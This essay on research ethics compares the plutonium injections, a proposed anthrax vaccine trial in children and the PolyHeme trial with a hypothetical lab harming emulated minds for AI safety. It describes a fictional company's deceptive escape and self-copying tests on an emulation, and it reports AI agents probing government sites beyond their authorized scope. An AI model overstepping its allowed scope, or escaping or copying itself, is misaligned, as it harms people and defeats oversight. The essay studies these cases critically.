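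A draft of the study report says that Rochester gave preference to patients who might benefit from a hospital stay of a month or more. Even if the stay was a kind of compensation, a patient who doesn't know she is in an experiment cannot decide whether it is enough to justify taking part.

The injections were meant to measure exposure. The AEC decided separately how much exposure was safe, and its method shows how an institution can treat a question in which it has a stake. In September 1949 experts from the United States, Britain and Canada cut the permitted amount of plutonium in a worker's body from 1 microgram to 0.1, because animal tests had shown that plutonium could be fifteen times as toxic as radium. Langham wrote to Shields Warren, the AEC's medical chief, that the new limit was unnecessarily low and might add millions of dollars to the cost of rebuilding Los Alamos. Four days later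 five scientists and administrators, including Langham, met in Washington, and Warren set the limit at 0.5 micrograms. Nobody took minutes. The new limit may well have been reasonable, since Langham also had scientific arguments and the figure was still in force when ACHRE reported in 1995, but the workers who would carry the plutonium in their bodies had no way to check.

### Why the AEC kept it secret

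In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients because he thought it would reveal nothing that the rules protected. Two months later an AEC reviewer blocked the release, warning that the report could expose the experimenters and the government to a "devastating lawsuit". A laboratory in Chicago asked again in July 1947, saying that two of its directors saw no danger to the national interest. The AEC still refused, on the stated ground that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. Officials said for decades that the secrecy was only for national security, but Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo ordering officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might turn public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

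Meanwhile, in 1947, the year of the Nuremberg Code, the AEC was writing better rules. In an April letter, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments on patients have some prospect of helping them, and that at least two doctors certify in writing that the patient had understood the explanation and was willing. In a November letter, he repeated the requirement of possible benefit and asked for the patient's informed consent in writing.

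ACHRE found that all seventeen injections before the April letter had broken both requirements, and that this was why they had to stay secret. Publishing them would have let the public judge the AEC by its own standard. The reform therefore gave officials a further reason to hide what had happened. It also protected later patients less than it should have, because consent guidelines from the AEC and other agencies often never reached the experimenters, according to the American Institute of Physics.

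Elmer Allen, the eighteenth patient, received his injection after the April letter. Two doctors attested that they had explained the experimental procedure and that he had agreed, so the paperwork looked much as Wilson wanted. But Wilson had also required that the injection have some prospect of helping the patient. It had none, and ACHRE thinks it unlikely that anyone told Allen so. His case is a warning about internal rules, because the doctors produced the required document while ignoring the requirement that would have stopped the experiment.

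The deception continued after the bomb project ended. In 1955 Hempelmann suggested that researchers pose as life insurance agents to examine AEC workers, and remarked that it was easier to find an excuse with hospital patients. When AEC-funded researchers examined surviving plutonium patients in 1973, they did not tell the patients why. AEC officials told Allen's doctor that the examination was connected with Allen's past treatment.

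ACHRE concluded that the injections were unethical because the doctors had used people as a mere means to others' ends and had deceived them. It accepted that the motives were national security and worker safety, but said wartime secrecy could justify hiding the metal's name from patients, not the fact that they were in an experiment. The doctors also had no need to deceive anyone, because people had written to the AEC offering themselves for radiation research, and the committee saw no reason to think volunteers would have been hard to find.

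### Emma and OpenMind

The doctors behind the plutonium injections were a small group working in secret during a war. Bradley and Saad imagine a respectable company doing something far worse to an emulation, largely in the open and for reasons that many people would applaud. In their story, AI systems cause a series of disasters in the 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the leading one at the time. By 2080 researchers see brain emulation as a way to make progress within the ban. The leading company in the field is OpenMind, technically a non-profit. Its staff sincerely hope to end wage labour and lengthen human life, and employees who have ethical doubts tend to leave quietly.

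Emma, whose consent came up in the last section, can barely think at first. OpenMind runs her for the equivalent of several million years before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and for about another million before she thinks coherently. At that point her intelligence triggers safety rules that require the company to test her in a virtual environment. Its engineers trick her into believing that she has escaped, and give her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If they dislike her choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They also attach stress and fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. After about ten million subjective years of this, OpenMind lets customers hire her for limited tasks while it tests groups of her copies for about ten billion more, compared with the 83 or so that the test request would take.

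The safety rules in the story are strict, and OpenMind follows them. But the rules exist to protect people from Emma, and each new test they require is performed on her.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives her, reshapes her beliefs and watches her thoughts without her knowledge. It puts her to work without fair pay or free agreement, confines her, limits her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They add that a mind so different from ours might be harmed in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

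The laboratory in the test request would avoid some of these. It would start from a scan of one adult, so it would not need to run a half-formed mind for millions of years, and it does not plan to sell the copies' labour. But it would still create people for its own purposes, make some of them suffer, and hold all of them in a place they could not leave without its permission.

OpenMind could try to prevent Emma's suffering by monitoring her for brain states that accompany pain in humans. Bradley and Saad doubt it would do so reliably, partly because the company's real incentive is to avoid the appearance that she is suffering. The AEC behaved the same way in 1947, when it tightened its rules for future patients but worked hard to conceal the earlier cases.

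### The greater-good defences

The company might say that Emma has a good life on the whole, perhaps because it gives her a great deal of pleasure to make up for the tests. But Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose later. Pleasure given to a later version of Emma also does nothing for an earlier version that the company deleted.

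OpenMind's more serious argument is that treating Emma well would lead to something even worse. It could say this in three ways.

- If OpenMind slows down, less ethical companies will build emulations first, and emulations as a whole will be worse off.
- If it tests less harshly, unsafe emulations could take control away from humanity.
- If it delays, everyone will wait longer for the benefits of emulation, and that loss would be far greater than the harm to Emma.

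Bradley and Saad answer all of these with a general warning. People have often committed atrocities against outsiders in the name of protecting their own group, so we should be sceptical when a company says it has to harm someone for the greater good. In other areas, we require a very strong justification for harming some people to possibly benefit others. The plutonium injections support this warning, because the project harmed hospital patients out of real concern for its own workers.

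They also reply to the argument about rivals. If every company cuts corners because it expects the others to, each helps create the race it feared. If they all treated their emulations well regardless, there would be much less of a race to fear. They do not claim that this settles the matter, since a company can't make its rivals behave well by behaving well itself. But they think the leading company, which is OpenMind, has a special duty not to set off such a race.

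They treat the other two defences less thoroughly. Their best answer to the argument about disempowerment comes from their discussion of self-defence, where they say that OpenMind can hardly claim to be protecting humanity from Emma when it made her knowing that she could be dangerous. This is a strong reply to OpenMind but a weaker one to the laboratory in the test request, which may be trying to prevent a catastrophe that other people's AI systems would cause. In that case, the laboratory is more like a bystander who could help. But if it also builds powerful AI, as the companies most interested in such research probably would, the reply applies fully.

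The argument from delay seems weakest to me in most cases, because the benefits would still arrive, only later. It is stronger if the work would lead to a cure for a fatal disease, since some people would die before it arrived.

Bradley and Saad write that aligning AI systems that merit moral consideration is not "unjustifiable in principle", and that they aim to show how heavy the burden of justification is. Like Sandberg, they do not accept doubt about whether emulations can feel as an excuse for mistreating them. Even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's would leave the company with that burden.

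### The case for letting the institution decide

An institution that wants to authorize its own experiment can cite its knowledge, its speed and its responsibility for the outcome. These are good reasons, and the bomb project had all of them to some degree in 1945.

The research institution had the relevant knowledge. Plutonium was a secret, so an outside committee could not have judged the experiment without learning what the government was hiding from its enemies. A laboratory working on dangerous AI might have similar secrets. The doctors were also right that the doses would cause no immediate illness and that the results would be useful. But they misjudged how long some of their patients would live, which was well within their expertise. And they could not tell from their knowledge of plutonium whether a particular patient would have agreed to help, which they could have learned by asking.

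Speed matters if a catastrophe is close. Oppenheimer endorsed the injections four days after the meeting that led to the proposal, and it is hard to imagine a committee of outsiders moving so fast. But more than seven months had passed since Mastick's accident, enough time to look for volunteers. The injections also continued after the war, and Allen's came more than a year and a half after Japan surrendered. An institution that claims emergency powers has to say when the emergency ends, and the bomb project never seems to have considered this for the injections.

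A harder argument to dismiss is that the people who will have to answer for the result should make the decision. If a committee refuses the test request and a catastrophe follows, people will blame the laboratory more than the committee, so the committee may be too ready to refuse. But the argument only works if the decision-makers do have to answer for the result. The AEC avoided this by controlling the records, and a public body did not hold the agency, its officials and the doctors accountable until 1995. ACHRE recommended apologies and compensation for people from whom the government had withheld information to avoid embarrassment or liability, or for their next of kin. A laboratory that controls the only record of what its copies went through could avoid blame even more easily.

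### What AI companies decide for themselves

AI companies already make many of their own decisions about catastrophic risk, such as whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. If they are wrong, most of the people harmed will be outsiders.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This condition resembles OpenMind's argument about rivals and has the same problem. If every company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race. Anthropic could reasonably reply that pausing alone then might only put a competitor in front.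 I think both points are right, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to individual companies.

Companies do sometimes stop even when stopping hurts them. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave up a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. So a company will not always rule in its own favour. But OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when it is confident.

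On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. An outsider with access to the files would have made the AEC's secrecy much harder to keep. But the company still decides unless the evaluators can also refuse permission.

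On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump described it as self-policing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

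All of this is about protecting people from AI systems. An evaluator with that job reviewing the test request would ask whether the copies could escape and whether the experiment would really lower the risk. Both questions matter, but the answers could be reassuring even if 100 copies spent a month in severe distress, and Emma's testers would have passed the same review.

The laboratory may decide alone to cancel the experiment, pay for a slower design that hurts nobody, or give up being first, because the losses from those decisions are its own. It may not accept losses on behalf of the copies, however good its reasons are. ACHRE allowed that extraordinary circumstances might justify using people in this way, but it found none in 1945, in the middle of a world war, because the doctors could have asked for volunteers. A laboratory that thinks its own case is different would first have to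 explain why it can't ask a copy to volunteer.

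## The ethics board: testing an anthrax vaccine on children

If the laboratory may not decide for the copies, the next candidate is an outsider with no stake in the result. Medical research already has such outsiders in ethics boards, which must approve research on people or animals before it starts. A board's job is easier when the subjects can also refuse for themselves. It is hardest when researchers want to expose healthy children to a risk for the benefit of other children, because the subjects gain nothing and somebody else has to agree for them. From 2011 to 2013 the US government considered such a study, a test of an anthrax vaccine on children, to prepare for a biological attack that might never come.

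### A simulated attack and a real proposal

In 2011 federal officials held an exercise called Dark Zephyr, which simulated a release of anthrax spores over a city like San Francisco. They concluded that they would have to vaccinate 7.6 million people, including 1.7 million under 18, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. About 2.5 million members of the armed forces had received the anthrax vaccine, but nobody had studied it in children. The government still planned to give children three doses after an attack.

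Officials could study how children react to the vaccine before an attack, using a few volunteers who would probably never need it, or wait and study the children who needed it after an attack. Nicole Lurie, the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness, put this choice to the National Biodefense Science Board, a panel of outside experts. CIDRAP News' *NBSB urges pre-attack studies of anthrax vaccine in kids* (2011) reports that in October 2011 the panel voted 12 to 1 for planning a study before any attack. Its chair, Patricia Quinlisk, cast the vote against. Another member, Ruth Berkelman, supported collecting the data but thought the ethics needed a separate review, and the panel added that condition.

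Supporters argued that without trials, doctors would have to give an untested vaccine to more than a million children at once if an attack came, so it was better to learn from a small group whose parents had had time to think. According to The Hastings Center, a representative of the American Academy of Pediatrics later testified that it would be unethical not to run the trials. Opponents answered that nobody knew whether an attack would happen. *Children Should Not Be Exposed to Anthrax Vaccine for Research Purposes* (2011), the advocacy group Public Citizen's summary of its letter to the government, called the proposed studies unethical. At the panel's meeting, a campaigner accused its members of protecting the vaccine company's profits.

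In January 2012 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, referred the question to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 13 advisers chaired by Amy Gutmann, the president of the University of Pennsylvania. The commission had finished a general review of protections for research subjects less than a month earlier, according to its staff in *Revisiting Research Ethics* (2013).

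### The rule for research on children

The rule at issue, 45 CFR 46.407, is the last of four sections in the federal regulations that sort research on children by risk and benefit. A local ethics board can approve studies under the first three.

- **Section 404** covers minimal risk, meaning no more than healthy children ordinarily meet in daily life or at a routine check-up.
- **Section 405** covers greater risk if the study offers the child a direct benefit, and if the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the available alternatives.
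- **Section 406** covers a "minor increase over minimal risk" without direct benefit, if the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has.
- **Section 407** covers studies that fit none of these. The board cannot approve them, but it can refer them to the health secretary.

A child who hasn't been exposed to anthrax gains no direct benefit from the vaccine, and a healthy child has no condition to study. So unless the trial posed only minimal risk, the ethics board would have to refer it to the secretary.

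Under section 407, which *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* reproduces, the board must next find that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The secretary then consults experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law, and invites public comment. She can approve the study if she agrees with the board's finding, the researchers will follow "sound ethical principles", and they have made adequate arrangements to ask for the parents' permission and the child's agreement, known as assent.

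Riskier research that cannot benefit the child normally requires both parents' permission, according to teaching material from the Clinical Center, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health. Parents can veto their child's participation, but they cannot enrol a child in a study that the board or the secretary has refused.

The department had already considered a biodefence vaccine under section 407, after researchers proposed in 2002 to give diluted smallpox vaccine to children aged two to five. Officials consulted experts and asked for public comment, but the trial never went ahead, so the anthrax planners had no approved trial to use as a model.

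They also had no settled answer to whether the secretary may approve any level of risk if the problem is serious enough. *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk* (Wendler 2013) shows that official bodies disagreed. The Institute of Medicine read the regulations as setting an upper limit on risk for children who would not benefit. The government's Office for Human Research Protections pointed out that section 407 contains no explicit limit. The experts who drafted the original recommendations in the 1970s had said that their "most difficult ethical issues" came from research with more than minimal risk and no benefit to the children, and two of them voted against allowing any such research.

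### The commission's ceiling

In its report *Safeguarding Children*, published on 19 March 2013, the commission advised that a trial before an attack should pose no more than minimal risk. If researchers could show that a minimal-risk trial was impossible, the case could go to national review under section 407, but the risk still could not exceed a minor increase over minimal. Gutmann gave a skin biopsy and a chest X-ray as examples of that level of risk.

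The commission also told researchers how they might reach that level. They should do more work with models, animals and adult volunteers, then test the vaccine in people aged 18 to 20. If those results were reassuring, a trial in 16- and 17-year-olds might count as minimal risk, and researchers could then move to progressively younger children. None of this had happened yet, so Gutmann said of the pediatric trial, "It would not be ethical to do it today," in an interview carried by the radio station WFDD.

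The report gives the stakes a limited role. A national panel would consider how bad exposure to anthrax would be, how likely it was, and how vital the information was. If the case was strong enough, it could justify a minor increase over minimal risk, but nothing higher, even for a very severe attack. According to UVA Today's *Arras, Bioethics Panel Face Toughest Test Yet With Anthrax Vaccine Research*, John Arras, a philosopher on the commission, gave its reason, which was that you do not expose children to serious harm when they do not stand to benefit. *Defining the Boundaries of a Right to Adequate Protection* (DeGrazia, Groman and Lee, 2017) defends a similar ceiling as part of a child's moral right to protection.

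Under this answer, if an attack came before the research was complete, children would receive a vaccine that nobody had studied in children, and doctors would learn about its effects as they used it. The commission tried to limit this problem by recommending that officials plan studies in advance and start them as soon as an attack happened. Those studies could involve more risk, because children who had been exposed might benefit from the vaccine. Michael Osterholm, a biosecurity expert, said in CIDRAP News' *Bioethics panel sets bar high for medical countermeasure studies in kids* (2013) that officials would face hard questions about missing data if an attack came and about injured children if it did not.

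Some commentators thought the conditions made a trial practically impossible. Arras did not know whether one would ever happen, but said this should not change the ethical conclusion. Six years later, *Use of Anthrax Vaccine in the United States* (Bower, Schiffer and colleagues, 2019), which gives the recommendations of the government's vaccine advisers, reported no data in children for a newer version of the vaccine.

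### The test request under the children's rule

No law would clearly require a board to review the test request, but if the laboratory agreed to follow the rule for children, the board would first have to decide what counts as minimal risk for a copy. If it used the risks that copies ordinarily face, a laboratory that edited its copies every day could argue that one more edit posed only minimal risk. Ethicists found the same problem with children who live in dangerous places, and many now measure risk against the lives of average, healthy children. By that standard, the board should compare the test's risks with those of a month of ordinary human life.

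A month of severe distress is far above minimal risk, so section 404 does not apply. Section 405 does not apply either, because the edits are not meant to benefit the copies, and the distress is too great for section 406. The only remaining option is review by the national panel.

The first difficulty is that section 407 covers problems affecting children, so researchers cannot use children to solve a problem that only adults have. By analogy, research on copies would have to address a problem that affects copies. The laboratory could argue that an AI catastrophe would end the copies' lives too, since somebody has to keep the computers running. This is plausible, but the laboratory could hardly claim to be protecting the copies' future if it planned to erase them after a month.

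The panel would then ask whether a gentler experiment could answer the question. The laboratory could start with one copy, make a mild edit for an hour, stop if the copy asked, and then decide whether it needed a longer run or a second copy. The commission's plan for working down through the age groups follows the same logic, but this approach is of limited help to the laboratory. Most people who have had the anthrax vaccine suffered little worse than a sore arm, and researchers mainly needed to find out whether children would react differently, so more evidence might have shown that the risk was small. The laboratory already expects 100 of its copies to suffer severely, and it would have to change the experiment to make that risk small, whatever a preliminary study found.

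Under the commission's ceiling, then, the panel would have to refuse even if its members believed the laboratory's claims. Suppose the experiment would give each of 100 copies one terrible month and cut the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction is equivalent to saving 80 million lives. A utilitarian would think it absurd to refuse, and many non-utilitarians would agree.

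The best defence of the ceiling is that a board will almost never be able to know such a number, because the laboratory would supply it and nobody could check it against past cases. Any laboratory working on a large enough danger can claim a benefit that outweighs any harm to its subjects, so a board that let the stakes override its limits would end up refusing none of them. The anthrax planners had better evidence, since the disease already existed and the vaccine had been in use for decades, but the commission still held them to the ceiling.

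This defence explains why a board should refuse, but not why the experiment would be wrong. If the number were reliable, the laboratory might be justified in going ahead even without the board's permission. A board gets its authority from the rules that set it up, and a board set up to protect subjects by limiting risk has no mandate to sacrifice some of them for everyone else.

The ceiling for children is also a poor fit for most copies, which could give the informed consent that children cannot. Wendler proposes letting teenagers who understand a study accept the same risks as competent adults if they agree and their parents give permission. A copy of an adult volunteer would understand at least as much as those teenagers, so the same reasoning supports asking each copy for its consent. The ceiling would then protect only copies that could not decide for themselves, and a laboratory should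 not start with those.

Wendler's other exception is for studies that offer some benefit besides the treatment itself. In one of his examples, a real section 407 case, researchers wanted to give a drug to healthy children who were donating bone marrow to a sick brother or sister. The expert panel judged the risk to be more than a minor increase over minimal, and its members disagreed about whether the rule allowed that. The panel recommended approval because helping a sibling might benefit the donor psychologically. Wendler warns that this kind of reasoning is open to abuse. The laboratory might say that its copies would be proud to have helped prevent a catastrophe, and it could make that true by editing them until they felt proud.

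### Who could act as a parent

A copy has no obvious parent to give permission for it. The laboratory made the copy but also wants to experiment on it. The source person shares the copy's memories and values, and would probably be a better choice. But parents usually live with their children afterwards and see the effects of what they agreed to, while the source person may have died in the scan or may never meet the copies.

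Medical Xpress (2012) reported that at a meeting of the commission, Gutmann wondered whether people who urged the vaccine trial would enrol their own children. One could similarly ask whether the laboratory's director would be willing to have her own brain scanned and 1,000 copies of herself put through the month. If not, she should explain why somebody else's copies are different. Her willingness would show that she was sincere, but she would still be volunteering others.

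Finding a good parent wouldn't get the request past the board, since parents can only veto research that the board has approved. A parent would matter more after an approval, when somebody has to watch the copies, insist on stopping the experiment if necessary, and argue about what happens when the month ends. The commission wanted sponsors to have a plan for treating or compensating injured children, but the laboratory has no such plan for its copies.

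The process is also slow. Nearly two years passed between Lurie's request and the commission's report, and by then nobody had even submitted a protocol for a trial. A laboratory that expected a catastrophe within months could not wait that long. But it could ask a board to review its plans before an emergency, as the commission suggested doing for research that would follow an attack.

### How well boards judge

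A board protects subjects only if it judges well, and there is some evidence that boards judge inconsistently. In 2001 the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog published a study in *Science* of 50 committees that review animal research at American universities and colleges. They collected 150 protocols the committees had recently reviewed and had a second committee review each one without knowing the first decision. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance, even when the experiments were painful or ended in the animal's death.

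The second committee worked only from documents and could not question the researchers, who may have improved their plans during the first review. The study may therefore understate how consistent boards are in practice. But a result no better than chance is hard to explain away, and a national panel judging a new kind of experiment would also depend heavily on what the laboratory wrote.

Boards that review research on children have a similar problem. The NIH Clinical Center course material cites a 2004 survey in which 188 board chairs rated the risk of procedures such as an allergy skin test and a lumbar puncture, and often put the same procedure in different categories. The course teaches that committees should compare data on a procedure's risks with data on the risks of daily life, instead of relying on members' impressions. No such data exist for editing a copy's mind. A ceiling does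 not solve this problem, because boards still have to decide whether a study exceeds it. It would still rule out the test request, since a month of severe distress is above any plausible ceiling.

Members may also have a financial interest in what they review. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals and reported in 2006 that 36 percent had a financial relationship with industry in the previous year. About 15 percent said their board had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors. In a follow-up published in 2015, about a third had such relationships. These ties do not prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and a board with no members who understand the industry might make worse decisions.

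Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid in brain emulation because the field has few experts. One of them, the fly researcher Philip Shiu, has a stake in Eon Systems. A board that excluded everyone with such a conflict might have no member who could tell whether an edit was necessary. It could let these experts give evidence without giving them a vote.

A laboratory could also apply to several boards until one approved its experiment. Sending every request to a single national panel would prevent this, but it would leave nobody to catch the panel's mistakes. Requiring the panel to publish its reasons before the experiment began would help, and the public comment stage of section 407 already does some of this.

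### Boards and guardians for artificial minds

Several writers have proposed ethical review for minds that are neither human nor animal. The philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel argued in a 2019 *Aeon* essay that AI research should have oversight committees like those for animal research. Martine Rothblatt, a technology entrepreneur, suggested a guardian for "mindclones", software copies of a person's mind, in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) recommends that research organisations adopt public commitments. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) proposes a system for existing ethics committees in which protections increase with the evidence that a subject is conscious.

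| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could refuse | Could high stakes override a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basl and Schwitzgebel | Scientists, AI designers, ethicists and members of the community | Projects whose ethical risks outweigh their benefits | Yes, since the committee would weigh the benefits |
| IEET (Rothblatt) | A review board, or a specialist psychiatrist or lawyer acting as guardian | Waking the mind, or moving to a fuller stage of consciousness | No provision for it; the guardian must put the subject first |
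| Butlin and Lappas | The research organisation, perhaps under pressure from funders | Its own projects | Nothing outside the organisation would prevent it |
| Wolfson | Ethics committees | Harmful tests that are not necessary or valuable enough | Possibly, since necessity and value can justify harm |

Basl and Schwitzgebel's committee would probably have the most trouble with the test request. It would have to weigh harm to 100 copies against a catastrophe, and Plous and Herzog found the animal research committees it is modelled on very inconsistent. Animal research rules also generally allow severe suffering if the expected benefit is large enough, so a copy protected by similar rules could be worse off than a child under the commission's rule.

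Rothblatt comes closest to giving the copy a parent. Her guardian must have the subject's best interests in mind and not be mainly concerned with the experiment's success. Researchers would ask for approval in stages, first to wake a small part of the mind for a short time, and would put it to sleep if their instruments showed serious trouble. A guardian who followed this rule could not agree to the test request, because the edits do not benefit the copy. But Rothblatt also suggests that the original's request is all the consent a mindclone needs, because she thinks the two are the same person. She compares this to a person's right to have plastic surgery. The comparison fails because the source person would not feel the distress. Rothblatt herself limits the patient's freedom, and does not allow a doctor to harm someone without a benefit that makes up for it.

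The staged approach also depends on building a mind in parts. Rothblatt would develop reasoning, feelings and memories separately and connect them only at the end, on the theory that pain without a self is not suffering. A scan of a whole brain would contain all of these at once. The laboratory could run it briefly, but could not start with a copy that had feelings without a self.

Butlin and Lappas wrote their principles for an earlier period, before anyone can confidently expect to build a conscious system, and say that other principles will be needed after that. One of theirs would let organisations develop conscious AI only if doing so contributed significantly to understanding AI consciousness and preventing its mistreatment, with effective measures to minimize suffering. The requested test would fail this condition because it has another purpose and would deliberately cause suffering.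 But an organisation can drop a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and would be tempted to do so in a catastrophe.

Wolfson addresses the problem that a researcher may have to risk hurting a system to find out whether it can be hurt. He draws on the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and debate, in which rabbis often had to rule on cases without settling what kind of being was involved. Under his proposal, systems that show no sign of inner experience get the same protection as equipment, those that show distress or express preferences get graduated protection, and those presumed to be conscious get full moral consideration. Committees would monitor systems throughout and suspend the research if signs of consciousness appeared.

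A committee that accepted Sandberg's assumption would put a copy in the highest tier from the start. If it put copies in the lowest tier, the experiment would have to stop at the first sign of distress, and the laboratory expects distress in 100 of them. Wolfson's framework relies on observable behaviour, so an edit that hid a copy's distress would also reduce its protection. The framework also gives more autonomy to subjects with greater abilities, which suits an unedited copy. Once the edits begin, the copy's abilities may fall, and the committee would have to step in just as its behaviour became harder to interpret.

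Rothblatt herself doubts that any such review would come in time. She expects the first mindclones to appear with little or no formal protection, because regulators will see "just code" until a mindclone persuades the public, in interviews and in court, that it is conscious.

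## The public: community consultation in the PolyHeme trauma trial

Rothblatt's mindclones would have to win public support before anyone protected them. The public also has the most to lose in an AI catastrophe, so a laboratory might ask it to approve the test request. American research law already has a procedure for consulting a community about experiments on people who cannot consent. Its best-known use was a trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme, which ambulance crews gave to badly injured patients, most of whom had no chance to agree.

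### The emergency rule

A man bleeding to death after a car crash cannot give informed consent, and his family may be an hour away. If researchers always needed consent, they could hardly ever test treatments for people like him. In October 1996 the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), created a "narrow exception" to informed consent in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*.

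The rule, 21 CFR 50.24, lets an ethics board waive consent if a doctor who is not involved in the study agrees. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the text. The board must find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients cannot consent, there is no time to reach anyone who could consent for them, and researchers cannot tell in advance who they will be;
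- the study may directly benefit the patients themselves, at a risk that is reasonable given their condition;
- researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.

Researchers or the board must also consult representatives of the communities where the study will run and from which the patients will come. Before the study starts, they must tell those communities about its plans, risks and expected benefits, and afterwards they must publish the results. An independent committee monitors the data. While there is still time to treat a patient, researchers try to find a legal representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must tell the patient or family about the study as soon as they can, and either may end the patient's participation without penalty.

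The community gives its views to the board but does not vote on the study. The board may refuse the study on ethical grounds, but it does not have to follow the community's views.

### What the PolyHeme trial did

Northfield Laboratories, a company in Illinois, made PolyHeme from haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. PolyHeme is compatible with every blood type and keeps for at least a year. Most ambulances carry no blood, so crews treat heavy bleeding with saline (salt water), which replaces the lost fluid but not the oxygen that the blood carried.

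The FDA approved the trial in March 2003, according to Agres's *Controversial blood trial continues*, and it began in 2004, according to The Vindicator's *Study using fake blood attacked*. Crews gave patients in shock from blood loss either PolyHeme or saline, chosen at random. In hospital, the saline group received blood as needed, and the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme for up to twelve hours or six units, unless the patient or a representative withdrew. The company planned for 720 patients and enrolled 714 at 29 trauma centres. Nearly four in five patients were men, and the average age was 37.

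Each hospital ran its own consultation. Denver's researchers advertised on the radio in English and Spanish and set up a website and a telephone line. According to Relias Media's *Ethical questions raised by emergency blood trial*, their lead investigator spoke to the city council on public access television, and several people at the meetings hoped to receive PolyHeme if they were ever hurt. In Durham, North Carolina, Duke University Hospital held public meetings over several weeks, and most attendees approved. Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital* (2005) explains that residents who objected could write in for an "opt out" bracelet to wear in case of an accident.

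In the published results, 13.4 percent of the PolyHeme group (about 47 of 350 patients) had died after 30 days, against 9.6 percent of the control group (about 35 of 364), a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors reported heart attacks in 3 percent of the PolyHeme patients and 1 percent of the rest, but experts who reviewed the records without knowing who had received what found no clear difference. The investigators still thought PolyHeme worth using where patients need blood and none is available. But the FDA refused to license it in April 2009 because the trial had missed its main goal and the balance of risk and benefit in trauma was "unfavorable", according to Northfield Laboratories' *Northfield Receives Complete Response Letter for PolyHeme(R) BLA* (2009).

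A bad result does not show that the community was wrong to allow the trial, since the trial was meant to find out whether PolyHeme worked. The more serious complaints were about the trial's design and how little the community knew.

### The hospital phase

In March 2006 Senator Charles Grassley (2006), who chaired the committee overseeing federal health programmes, sent the FDA an open letter by three ethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson. They supported research under the emergency rule and accepted the ambulance phase, because saline cannot correct this kind of shock and the crews had nothing better to offer. But the hospitals had blood, the standard treatment, and doctors were withholding it from patients who had not agreed to this. The ethicists argued that the waiver of consent should end as soon as suitable blood was available. After that, they thought it was reasonable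 to compare PolyHeme with blood only in patients who consented.

The company answered that blood was also unsatisfactory, citing growing evidence that early transfusions harm the immune system. Kipnis and his co-authors accepted that blood has risks, but replied that if "unsatisfactory" meant merely imperfect, the exception would cover almost everyone.

They also asked why the hospital phase lasted twelve hours, when trauma patients usually reach such hospitals within one. They inferred that it was meant to mimic the situation of wounded soldiers who cannot be evacuated. If so, civilians in hospital would bear any extra risk for the benefit of soldiers overseas, who were "a different population". *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a later scientific review, confirms that the designers chose the twelve-hour limit to mimic places where blood is unavailable. The median patient in the trial reached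 hospital in 26 minutes.

### What the community knew

Relias Media's *ED patients unsure about waiving consent* describes a survey of nearly 500 emergency patients in Albany, New York, about research without consent. About 80 percent agreed that doctors need to do such studies, but only a third would have joined one or enrolled a relative. After national press coverage, about 8 percent had heard of the PolyHeme trial. Wayne Triner, who led the survey, asked how the rest could have known to opt out.

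Triner described opting out as intrinsic to the regulations, but the rule's text provides only for a relative's objection and for leaving the trial later. The bracelets were an addition to the rule, and they were not reliable. UAB's *Opt out of trauma research*, which offers a bracelet for a trial running from 2023 to 2026, warns that wearers might still be enrolled, in which case the researchers will not use their information.

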